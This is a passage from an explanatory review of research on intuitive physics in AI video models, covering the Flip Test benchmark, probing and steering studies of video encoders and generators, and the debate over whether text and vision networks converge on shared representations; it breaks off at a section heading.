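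In one of the simulated pairs, a 20 cm cube sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in frame A and 2.9 cm past it in frame B, so the cube should stay in A and fall in B. Both frames come with the same prompt, which mentions that the outcome depends on how far the cube overhangs. Each model generates one video per frame. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, label what each video shows as "stay", "fall" or "unclear", without access to the correct answer. The pair counts as solved only if both judges label A "stay" and B "fall".

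Six of the 11 models made the box fall in both videos. This was correct only for B, so they got half the frames right but scored nothing for the pair. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 got both wrong, showing the box falling in A and staying in B. The judges found three models' videos unclear and disagreed about the remaining model's. No model solved any of the 15 box pairs.

Tossing a coin for each frame would solve 25 per cent of pairs (½ × ½), because both answers in a pair must be right. A model that always gives the same answer solves none. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had the best average, 18.3 per cent. It solved 31.3 per cent of real pairs and 5.3 per cent of simulated ones, the highest score any model got on simulated pairs. Size and specialised training made little difference. Cosmos3-Super, Nvidia's flagship model for robots and other physical systems, averaged 13.7 per cent, and Wan2.2,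 an open general-purpose generator, averaged 14.0 per cent.

A score below chance sounds as if the models were worse informed than a coin, but the breakdown for Omni Flash suggests otherwise.

| Result, out of 150 pairs | Simulated | Real | Coin (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 8 | 47 | 37.5 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 100 | 86 | 75 |
| Opposite outcomes, wrong way round | 4 | 4 | 37.5 |
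| Unclear, or judges disagree | 38 | 13 | 0 |

Coin flips do well because their answers vary. If a model's answers had nothing to do with the scene, it should reverse a pair, getting it the wrong way round, about as often as it solves one. On real pairs, Omni Flash solved 47 and reversed four. In total, the 11 models solved real pairs 307 times and reversed them 55 times, compared with 60 and 42 times for simulated pairs. This suggests that the models respond to something relevant in the real scenes, although usually not enough to change the outcome, but there is little sign that they do so in the simulated ones.

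Luo and colleagues suspect that familiar visual cues help with the real scenes, and the results on individual tasks support this. The models solved 52.7 per cent of the pairs in which a hand holds either a small cup over a large one or the reverse, a task that requires a rough comparison of two sizes. They solved only 4.5 per cent of the pairs with an object at the edge of a table, which require a measurement.

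### Sensitivity in the right place

A model could also pass some pairs by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture changes. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four simulated frames, evenly spaced at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the boundary. For the box, that means sliding it outwards three times by the same amount. Only the middle step takes it past the tipping point. They define

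selective sensitivity = flip rate on the middle step − flip rate on the outer steps

The video models' scores ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. These models changed their predictions as often for a harmless shift as for a decisive one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that was given the same frames and answered in words, changed its answer on 61 per cent of the middle steps and 15 per cent of the outer ones, for a score of 0.46.

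The strictest test moved the box and three other kinds of scene across the boundary in 30 steps. The correct probability of the event jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. For the three video models tested, the probability differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides and stayed flat even at the far ends of the range, where the answer is obvious to a person. Two vision-language models had differences of 0.62 and 0.58, though they began predicting the event too early.

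### Drawing the outcome or working it out

To test drawing by itself, Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt. Omni Flash then solved 73.7 per cent of pairs (86.7 per cent of the real ones and 60.7 per cent of the simulated ones). This version was slightly easier to pass because only one judge scored it, but that does not explain the improvement. Even if that judge had passed every pair on which the two judges disagreed in the original test, the original average would have been at most 31 per cent. Most of the failures therefore come from working out the outcome. Drawing is a smaller problem, though the model still failed on over a quarter of the pairs when told the outcome.

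They also ran other kinds of predictor on the same frames, all built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Predictor | Real pairs solved, per cent | Sweep frames correct, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Best video model (Omni Flash) | 31.3 | Flat response, no comparable figure |
| Vision-language model, answering directly | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Agent that measures the image with code | 93.3 | Over 99 |

Only 38 per cent of the direct answers were correct at the steps closest to the boundary. The agent wrote short programs to measure the image, for instance to find how far the box stuck out, and then reasoned from the measurements. This removed nearly all the errors on the sweeps. In a further version, the agent rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator, but running the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases, because the physics was easy once it had the measurements.

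Kang and colleagues found scenes in which a ball and a gap differed in size by about a pixel, too little for the frame to show whether the ball would get through. In the Flip Test, the agent's success shows that the frames nearly always contain enough information to predict the outcome, so missing information can explain few of the video models' errors there.

The table shows only that, given the same picture, a system that answers in words can be right where a system that answers in video is wrong. It doesn't isolate the effect of training on text or on video, because Gemini 4 Argon trained on images as well as text, and the video models learned from captioned clips and take text prompts. Argon also had Python and about ten minutes per frame. Its task was easier too, because it only had to name an outcome, while the video models had to draw one that a judge could recognise.

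There are also reasons to doubt the judging. Both judges are Gemini models, as are the best video model and the systems that beat it, and most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In a check on 600 videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same label as a person 79 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate could change the ranking of models with similar scores. They are unlikely to explain the near-zero selective sensitivity, because the same judges labelled the videos on both sides of the boundary and random errors affect both kinds of step equally.

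Sampling only one video per frame is a more serious limit for individual pairs. If a model gave the box a 60 per cent chance of falling in frame B and a 40 per cent chance in frame A, one video from each would often fail to show the difference. Over hundreds of frames, such a preference should have appeared in the flip rates or the sweeps, but it did not appear in either for the simulated scenes.

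Networks in one study tracked a ball's velocity almost perfectly, while networks in another did not account for a box hanging off a desk. I think the most likely reason is the difference in training data. Kang and colleagues trained their networks on millions of clips that varied the very quantity they were tested on. Ordinary footage rarely shows the same box on the same desk at 30 different overhangs, so a generator can do well in training by drawing whatever usually happens to boxes near edges. Luo and colleagues suggest using minimal pairs in training, so that nearly identical scenes with different futures stay distinct inside the network, but they have not tried it. Their test also cannot show whether the overhang is missing from these networks' activations or present but unused. The second possibility is plausible because other researchers have decoded physical quantities from the activations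 of video models.

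## What has been found inside video predictors?

Developmental psychologists sometimes show infants an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and measure whether they look at it longer than at a possible one. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave a version of this test to V-JEPA, Meta's latent predictor, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA doesn't have to generate images, so the test measures its expectations about objects separately from any skill at rendering them.

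### Prediction error as a test of physics

V-JEPA predicts a summary ẑ for a hidden part of a clip, and its encoder computes the summary z of what the clip really shows there. Surprise is the distance between the two:

surprise = ‖ẑ − z‖

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and each summary has only two numbers (real ones have far more). The network predicts (0.8, 0.1). If the ball comes out the other side, the true summary is (0.7, 0.2) and the surprise is 0.14. If the ball has vanished, the true summary is (0.1, 0.9) and the surprise is 1.06. The clip with the greater surprise in a matched pair counts as the impossible one.

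This test doesn't use a trained probe, so the result can't come from a probe that has itself learned to recognise impossible clips. On three sets of test clips (IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel), V-JEPA's surprise was significantly higher for the impossible events. The effect was clearest in networks that predict summaries instead of pixels. Garrido and colleagues think this challenges the view that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics.

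Surprise also rises when a clip is hard to predict for ordinary reasons, such as a lot of movement. Comparing two matched clips removes most of this problem. But the result did not carry over well to the harder clips in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which have more realistic scenes and demand more short-term memory. Predicting summaries no longer gave a clear advantage, since two latent predictors and two pixel predictors all scored around chance overall. Some still exceeded 65 per cent on clips that tested whether objects persist or move continuously.

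### A jump a third of the way through

Surprise measures only the final prediction. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder trained to fill in missing pixels, to find where inside each network possible and impossible clips become distinguishable. They used IntPhys pairs in which the two clips diverge at a single frame, for example when a cube turns into a cone.

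In the first third of V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their accuracy then jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent, peaked in the middle of the network and declined towards the output. Accuracy jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2 model, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

Joseph and colleagues ran the same analysis on other tasks to test whether other things also become readable at that depth. Probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions showed no such jump, but a probe for detecting shuffled frames did. This suggests that the change relates to how events unfold over time. In simulated clips of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction of motion reliably only from the jump onwards.

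Joseph and colleagues then tested whether the network stores motion direction and plausibility in the same dimensions of its activations. Let Q_A and Q_B be sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the dimensions from which probes read each quantity. The share of B that lies within A is

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / dim(B)

At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested, probes read motion direction from 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. These 136 included 12.9 per cent of the dimensions associated with plausibility. A random set of the same size would include 13.3 per cent on average, so the two sets overlapped no more than chance would predict.

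Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse motion direction to judge plausibility. They contrast it with a physics engine, a program that updates a small set of variables, such as positions and velocities, and uses them for everything. But a system can compute one quantity from another and store the result elsewhere, as a spreadsheet does when it calculates area from length and width and puts it in a separate column. IntPhys is also a poor test of reuse, because a network can detect that a cube has become a cone without representing which way the cube was moving.

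Joseph and colleagues got better evidence about how the two are related by intervening on the network. They blocked attention between nearby parts of the clip, only in the layers around the jump, and measured how well probes worked afterwards.

| Attention blocked within | Motion direction, R² | Possible or impossible, per cent | Image classification, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
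| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Detecting impossible clips and detecting motion direction both depend on local attention, while recognising still images hardly does. But blocking three time steps destroyed the plausibility signal and left most of the motion signal intact, and the combination in the last row had nearly the opposite effect. The probe therefore uses at least some information other than motion direction to detect impossible clips.

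### Running a generator backwards

An encoder such as V-JEPA computes activations for any clip it receives. A diffusion generator starts from noise, so it is less obvious which activations belong to a given real clip. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, dealt with this by running generators backwards. Generation goes from pure noise at time t = 0 to a clean clip at t = 1, and at each step the network computes a velocity v, the rate at which the compressed clip Z should change. To go backwards, they started with a real clip and subtracted the change:

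Z(t − Δt) ≈ Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t)

After 100 such steps, the researchers had a noise pattern from which the generator could recreate the clip with only minor flaws. They recorded the activations during these steps and trained linear probes on them to classify single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible.

Halfway along the path, the average accuracy was 81.27 per cent for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36 per cent for the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2. Two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat all four encoders in the comparison. Probes on the compressed clips, before they entered the transformer, scored 50 per cent. The generators are trained only to remove noise, yet their transformers bring out a difference that a linear probe cannot find in the input.

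The activations also contained information about position and velocity, in addition to plausibility. Using simulated balls from Kang and colleagues' dataset, Esmati and colleagues decoded a ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99.

### Does latent prediction or diffusion encode more physics?

Another study from the same month, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the ranking. It compared versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE with the generator LTX-Video. One test used minimal pairs from the MVP benchmark, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe classified both clips correctly. The linear probe received the average of a clip's activations, while the attentive probe, itself a small transformer, received the activations for each place and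 time separately.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each probe got right at its best layer. The figures for shuffled frames come from a single training run.

| Network | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Attentive probe, frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 72 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 | 64 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 70 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 35 |

With a linear probe, which Esmati and colleagues used, the generator, LTX-Video, was slightly ahead here too, but it fell behind V-JEPA with more powerful probes. A nonlinear probe given the same averages got 87.7 per cent of pairs right for V-JEPA and 68.6 per cent for LTX-Video, and V-JEPA also did better with the attentive probe. Results on IntPhys 2 were similar. V-JEPA and LTX-Video were almost level with linear probes, getting 48.4 and 49.7 per cent of scenes right, but with attentive probes VideoMAE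 reached 73.9 per cent and LTX-Video only 48.4 per cent.

An attentive probe can compare different moments of a clip, so it may compute some of the physics itself. To check this, Punzo and colleagues retrained the probe with random labels, and its scores collapsed. But no probe could learn to classify new clips from random labels, so this control cannot show how much of the physics the probe computes. Training the same probe on an untrained network would be more informative.

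The case for V-JEPA is also weakened by its attentive probe still getting 72 per cent of pairs right when the frames were shuffled. Some violations remain visible in a shuffled clip, since an object that changes shape will have one shape in some frames and another in the rest. Still, much of V-JEPA's score does not depend on the order of events, while LTX-Video's depends on it heavily.

The studies also differ in how they calculate scores and how many frames they use. Esmati and colleagues' main comparison averages over all of a network's layers, which lowers V-JEPA 2's score by including the early layers, where Joseph and colleagues found almost nothing. Punzo and colleagues report the score from the best layer. They gave every network 16 frames, while the generators in Esmati and colleagues' study received 81 or 97. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues themselves found generators and encoders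 about equal, with accuracies between roughly 55 and 68 per cent.

Neither study trained networks on the same footage with different objectives, so neither isolates the effect of latent prediction or diffusion. The evidence shows at most that both kinds of training can produce networks from which physical plausibility can be read.

### Speed, momentum and gravity

A probe might detect an impossible clip from a visual oddity rather than a physical quantity. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) therefore decoded quantities with exact values. They simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a thrown ball, with a different strength of gravity in each throw. They added noise to the compressed clips, ran each through a generator once, and trained linear probes on the activations.

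Gravity is a demanding target because no single frame reveals it. If a thrown ball is 0.85, 1.10 and 1.15 metres high at moments one second apart, then

g = −(1.15 − 2 × 1.10 + 0.85) = 0.20 m/s²

(The simulated gravity was weak, so the ball stayed in the air.) A network has to combine at least three positions to get this number.

The table gives the probes' R² for activations around the objects when the clip contains equal amounts of signal and noise. The figures in brackets are for the same kind of probe on the generator's input.

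| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of the colliding balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

The results for gravity are much more impressive than those for speed, which was already fairly easy to read from the input, partly because the compression combines several frames. The ball's positions imply the gravity, and the transformers turn that information into a form that a linear probe can read. Kneifl and colleagues describe the transformers as adding information that their input lacks, but strictly speaking a network cannot add information about a particular clip.

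Wan stores information about gravity mainly near the ball. The tokens on and just around the ball, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, predicted gravity with an R² of 0.92, while the average over all tokens gave an R² of 0.13. A region of the same size elsewhere in the picture was much less informative. V-JEPA 2 seems to work differently, because Joseph and colleagues could read motion direction from patches all over the frame once it had become available.

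Kneifl and colleagues also found that activations for moments before a collision carried substantial information about a ball's speed after it. They call this anticipation, but attention in these generators covers the whole clip, so the information may have come from the later frames.

A result from Kneifl and colleagues casts some doubt on a conclusion by Esmati and colleagues. When Esmati and colleagues took 20 backward steps instead of 100, the probe's accuracy for WAN fell from 82 to 57 per cent, although the recreated clip still looked right. They inferred that the physical signal depends on the exact path between noise and clip. But Kneifl and colleagues ignored the path and just added noise, and they could still decode speed and gravity very well. Perhaps only the plausibility signal depends on the path, or perhaps large backward steps produce inputs the network wasn't trained on.

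### Probes in new scenes

Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the probes depended on details of their training scenes. They swapped the wooden floor for a chequered one, the ball for a drinks can, the overhead camera for a side view, and two colliding balls for five. The original probes failed at first, with a median R² of 0.16 across all generators, but their readings still rose and fell with the true values, as if they were in the wrong units.

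Kneifl and colleagues then adjusted only the scale and offset of each probe, using ten clips from the new scene. The median R² rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora's median had been 0.84 within the original scenes, so a good score there did not guarantee that a probe would transfer to a new scene.

### Changing the video

Most of these results concern what a probe can read. To test whether a generator uses the information it encodes, Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They began with 52 random starting points from which each generator made the ball roll left. They then regenerated the clips, pushing one block's activations towards the probe's direction for "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps.

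| Ball now rolls right, per cent of clips | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations pushed towards "right" | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Prompt says that the ball rolls right | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Activations pushed towards "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the best evidence so far that a video generator uses a physical quantity that researchers can decode from it. However, the intervention was rather imprecise and often seems to have damaged the video. The push towards "left" should have changed nothing, but automatic tracking classified only 77, 50 and 33 per cent of the clips as rolling left afterwards. In the others, the motion was ambiguous or the tracking unreliable.

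The push also used a different vector for each token, and each token stands for a particular place and time. So it may have worked by putting the ball's appearance on the right-hand side of later frames, without changing any representation of its motion. Steering the ball by applying one vector to every token would be better evidence of a general variable for direction, but this failed. Kneifl and colleagues also failed to steer other quantities, such as speed or gravity.

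Joseph and colleagues edited motion direction in V-JEPA 2, but they checked the result only with a separate probe trained on different clips. When they used 20 successive probes to make the edit, the separate probe's reading went from 83 degrees away from the target to 12. With five or fewer, it stayed more than 50 degrees away. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, a single vector at each layer was enough to change who owned a square. A next test would use V-JEPA 2's own predictor. If the edit makes a ball move upwards, the predicted summary should resemble the summary of a real clip in which the ball moves upwards.

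### Readable in one place, sensitive in another

Esmati and colleagues tested which parts of a generator matter for plausible motion by adding random noise to the output of one block at a time throughout generation. They then used their probes to score how implausible the resulting video was.

| Generator | Block where plausibility was most readable | Where noise did most harm |
|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 22 of 30 | Blocks 0–8, especially 3–5 |
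| CogVideoX-2B | 21 of 30 | First few blocks |
| LTX-2B | 17 of 28 | Early and late blocks, less in the middle |

If the later blocks relied heavily on the plausibility signal, we might expect noise to do the most harm where that signal is clearest. It didn't, which is one reason not to assume that the generator uses a signal just because a probe can read it. But the generator may still use this one. Noise in block 4 disrupts everything the next 25 blocks compute, whereas noise in block 22 comes after most of the computation is done. The noise also damages colours, shapes and whatever else a block carries, and the harm is itself measured with a probe. A more direct test would be to remove only the dimensions that the plausibility probe reads at block 22.

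### Measured against the text experiments

The video studies have matched several of the steps that made the Othello result convincing, but the interventions are weaker.

| Check | Networks trained on symbols | Networks trained on video |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An untrained copy of Othello-GPT | The compressed input, but no untrained network |
| Transfer to new cases | Place probes worked partly for missing countries | Physical quantities transferred well in two of three generators, after rescaling |
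| Editing the state changes the output | Othello edits removed nearly all errors for the altered board | Edits reversed a ball in 31–45 per cent of clips |
| Further consequences follow | The whole set of legal moves changed, even on unreachable boards | No test yet |
| Same state, same future | Compression tests on taxi routes and Othello | No test yet |

Even random attention mixes information from different frames, so some of the advantage over the compressed input could come from that mixing. There was no untrained network for comparison to test this. On transfer, however, the evidence from video predictors is arguably better than the evidence for maps and dates in language models.

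Researchers could use the colliding balls to test whether a video generator applies a rule connecting one state to the next. If they could double the first ball's represented speed before contact, a generator that applies such a rule should show the second ball leaving the collision faster, by an amount that depends on its mass. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes read states and do not test whether the network represents the laws that relate them.

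### Recognising an event and predicting it

Esmati and colleagues claim in their subtitle that video diffusion models can "know more than they show". These results do contrast with the Flip Test, where Wan2.2, a later model in the same family as two of the generators here, did poorly. But a generator in the Flip Test has to predict the outcome from one frame, while the probing studies give the network the entire clip, including the frames in which the ball rolls or the object vanishes. Reading a ball's speed from such a clip shows the network can recognise motion, which is easier than predicting it.

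V-JEPA's surprise score is closer to a test of prediction, because the network fills in a part of the clip that is hidden from it. But the score depends only on which of two given outcomes is closer to the network's prediction. A network could choose correctly between a ball that reappears and one that vanishes without predicting either very accurately.

To find out whether a generator encodes something it fails to use, researchers need to probe it while it is predicting. They could give it only the first frame of the box at the edge of the desk, read the overhang from its activations during generation, and record whether the box falls in the same run. If a probe can read the overhang accurately but the box falls whatever the overhang is, the generator encodes the overhang without using it, and the remedy would be training that makes later layers use it. If the probe fails, even with controls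 for the wrong coding, the generator probably never computes the overhang, and the remedy would be training that makes the network compute it.

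## Do text-trained and vision-trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Researchers can compare a text-trained network with a vision-trained one by giving captions to the first and the matching pictures or clips to the second, then checking whether both represent the same items as similar. The degree of match is called representational alignment. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that alignment rises as networks improve, whatever kind of data they learn from, because the same world produces all the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Text and images correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good networks converge on a statistical model of the world that produces them.

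If so, the choice between text and video would affect how quickly a network learns about the world more than what it eventually represents.

### Why one world might produce one representation

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many different tasks. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

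They back this up with a derivation for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of events z. A camera turns each event into an image x and a writer turns it into a sentence y, and no two events produce the same image or sentence. One network learns to tell images that occur close together in time from random pairs, and another learns the same for sentences. In the best such networks, the inner product of two representations equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations, plus a constant. PMI is the measure of co-occurrence used in the colour study. Two events occur together equally often whether someone films them or describes them, so

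⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ − c = PMI(z₁, z₂) = ⟨g(y₁), g(y₂)⟩ − c′

where f and g are the image and text representations and c and c′ are constants. Colour gives some support for this. When Huh and colleagues counted which colours occur together in photographs, they got roughly the same arrangement of colours as language models learn from text.

The derivation fails when a description leaves something out. For example, "a box at the edge of a desk" fits both frames of a minimal pair in the Flip Test, but the box falls in only one of them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information the two kinds of data share limits how closely the representations can align.

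### Counting shared neighbours

Their measure takes each item i, finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, and calculates how much the two lists overlap:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists. Suppose we give five clips to a video network and their captions to a text network, with k = 2.

| Item | Nearest two, video network | Nearest two, text network | Shared |
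|---|---|---|---|
| Dog runs | Horse runs, cup falls | Dog sleeps, horse runs | 1 |
| Dog sleeps | Cup stands, dog runs | Dog runs, horse runs | 1 |
| Horse runs | Dog runs, cup falls | Dog runs, dog sleeps | 1 |
| Cup falls | Dog runs, horse runs | Cup stands, dog runs | 1 |
| Cup stands | Dog sleeps, cup falls | Cup falls, dog sleeps | 2 |

The lists share 6 of 10 places, so the alignment is 0.6. The networks score this high even though the video network groups the items mainly by movement and the text network mainly by subject. Random lists would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so the alignment is only 0.1 above chance.

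Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10 nearest neighbors, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

### More frames and more captions

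Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, extended the comparison to video and found that the test data explained much of the gap. They tested 121 vision and language models, mainly on 1,024 ten-second YouTube clips, each captioned by ten people. Most of the detailed results compare Gemma 2, a text-only language model, with two vision models trained without text, the video encoder VideoMAEv2 and the still-image model DINOv2.

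With one caption per clip, DINOv2 scored about 0.21 on a single frame and 0.22 when they averaged its representations of eight frames. VideoMAEv2 did best of all the models trained without text. Going from one caption to ten raised alignment by 60 per cent on average. The results fitted the formula

score = S − C₁ f^(−α) − C₂ c^(−β)

where f is the number of frames, c is the number of captions, and S is the score that the pair of models would approach with unlimited frames and captions. For VideoMAEv2, S is 0.41, C₁ is 0.15, C₂ is 0.13, α is 0.75 and β is 1.30. The formula then gives 0.13 for one frame and one caption, and 0.40 for 80 frames and ten captions. The equivalent figures for DINOv2 are 0.19 and 0.36, so the video model gains more from extra frames.

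Among video models trained without text, those that aligned better with Gemma 2 were usually also better at recognising actions and estimating depth and camera movement. Alignment was only weakly linked to performance at tracking individual points. The results apply mainly to encoders, because Zhu and colleagues found that video generators align only weakly with text.

### Correcting for chance

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) is more sceptical. It identifies two ways larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. If a network uses thousands of numbers to represent each of 1,024 items, some measures will find accidental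 matches. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. Let τ be a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

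max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the raw score is 0.50 and τ is 0.40, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, one of the measures, compares the two networks' similarity values for every pair of items. Its correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the distances between neighbours did not match. The pattern was similar for VideoMAE models and text, though only the two larger video models showed a clear rise in shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

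This weakens Søgaard's argument that text can fix what words refer to. In the three towns example, we could match names to dots because the distances were the same. Lists of neighbours contain less information than distances, although lists for thousands of items might still rule out most wrong matches.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and looks at *which* items are related, while CKA is global and looks at *how similar* they are. The paper introduces a global measure of which items are related. For each network, it joins all the items using links with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks share. Agreement on links remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. When the lengths of the shared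 links also had to match, the scores fell and the trend flattened. The pattern was the same for video and text.

So the convergence may extend beyond immediate neighbours. But such a road network always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so some of this global agreement is local agreement counted again.

### Larger comparison sets

In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can agree on it just because the set contains no better match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours in much larger sets. They compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

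| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With more items to search, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make. Pairs of models that share a modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Alignment between images and text also stayed stable when k was kept at 1 per cent of the items. VideoMAEv2 and Gemma 2 showed the same pattern on up to 100,000 clips.

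Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration may mean only that both networks represent cars as similar to other cars.

A score of 0.008 is still more than 10,000 times what chance would give with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would match at every level of detail, which is a valid objection to the claim of full convergence. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the networks and how much from the captions, because a caption rarely mentions pose, while two vision models given the same image both receive that information.

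One experiment tested whether language and vision models represent images differently because captions leave out visual detail. Gemini wrote captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The rank correlation between distances in a vision model and those in a language model rose with caption length, but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. Across all images, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level found between vision models. This suggests that missing detail is not the whole explanation, though Gemini's captions may still have left some out.

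Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and vision models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. The ImageNet figures support this less clearly than the shrinking neighbour scores do, because text and vision models agreed roughly as well within classes as between them, relative to how well vision models agreed with each other. Within classes, the correlation between text and vision models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the correlation between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

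They also tested whether alignment keeps rising with newer language models, using 55 models and the original 1,024 images. It did not when they measured capability by four tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion.

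### Cleaner captions

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the trend does continue with better captions. They measured how strongly 21 language models' alignment with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, correlated with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| CC3M: short and machine-written | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
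| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed and human-written | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarised to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The last row shows that length alone doesn't explain the difference. Alignment on DOCCI also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of math word problems. Herbst and colleagues think that alignment reflects the kind of factual knowledge that pictures also contain, rather than general ability.

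On DOCCI and another set with human-written captions, the separately trained models scored above 0.3. This was higher than CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 found for two models of the same modality. All these comparisons used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so they address the claim that the trend has stopped, but not the finding that agreement nearly vanishes when the set is large. None of them included video.

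### What the matching networks share

The agreement between language and vision models seems to depend more on content than on appearance. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) measured how well a linear map could predict a language model's representation of a caption from a vision model's representation of the image, and the reverse. Turning the images grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made little difference. Removing the objects and leaving only the background, such as grass or a wall, lowered the scores considerably. Scrambling the words of the captions did too, at least when the map went from images to text.

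In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare how activations affect the networks' outputs, as well as how similar the representations are. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each class in networks that classify ImageNet pictures. They then fitted a single rotation between the two sets of directions using nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others.

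Rotating a new word's direction into a classifier and adding it to the activations raised the score for that object above those of almost all other classes. The method also worked in reverse. The classifiers had never received text, although people had chosen and named their 1,000 classes. These results are stronger evidence than a similarity score because they show that a direction from one network has the corresponding effect in the other. But the effect concerns which object is present, not what will happen to it.

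### Similar items and different futures

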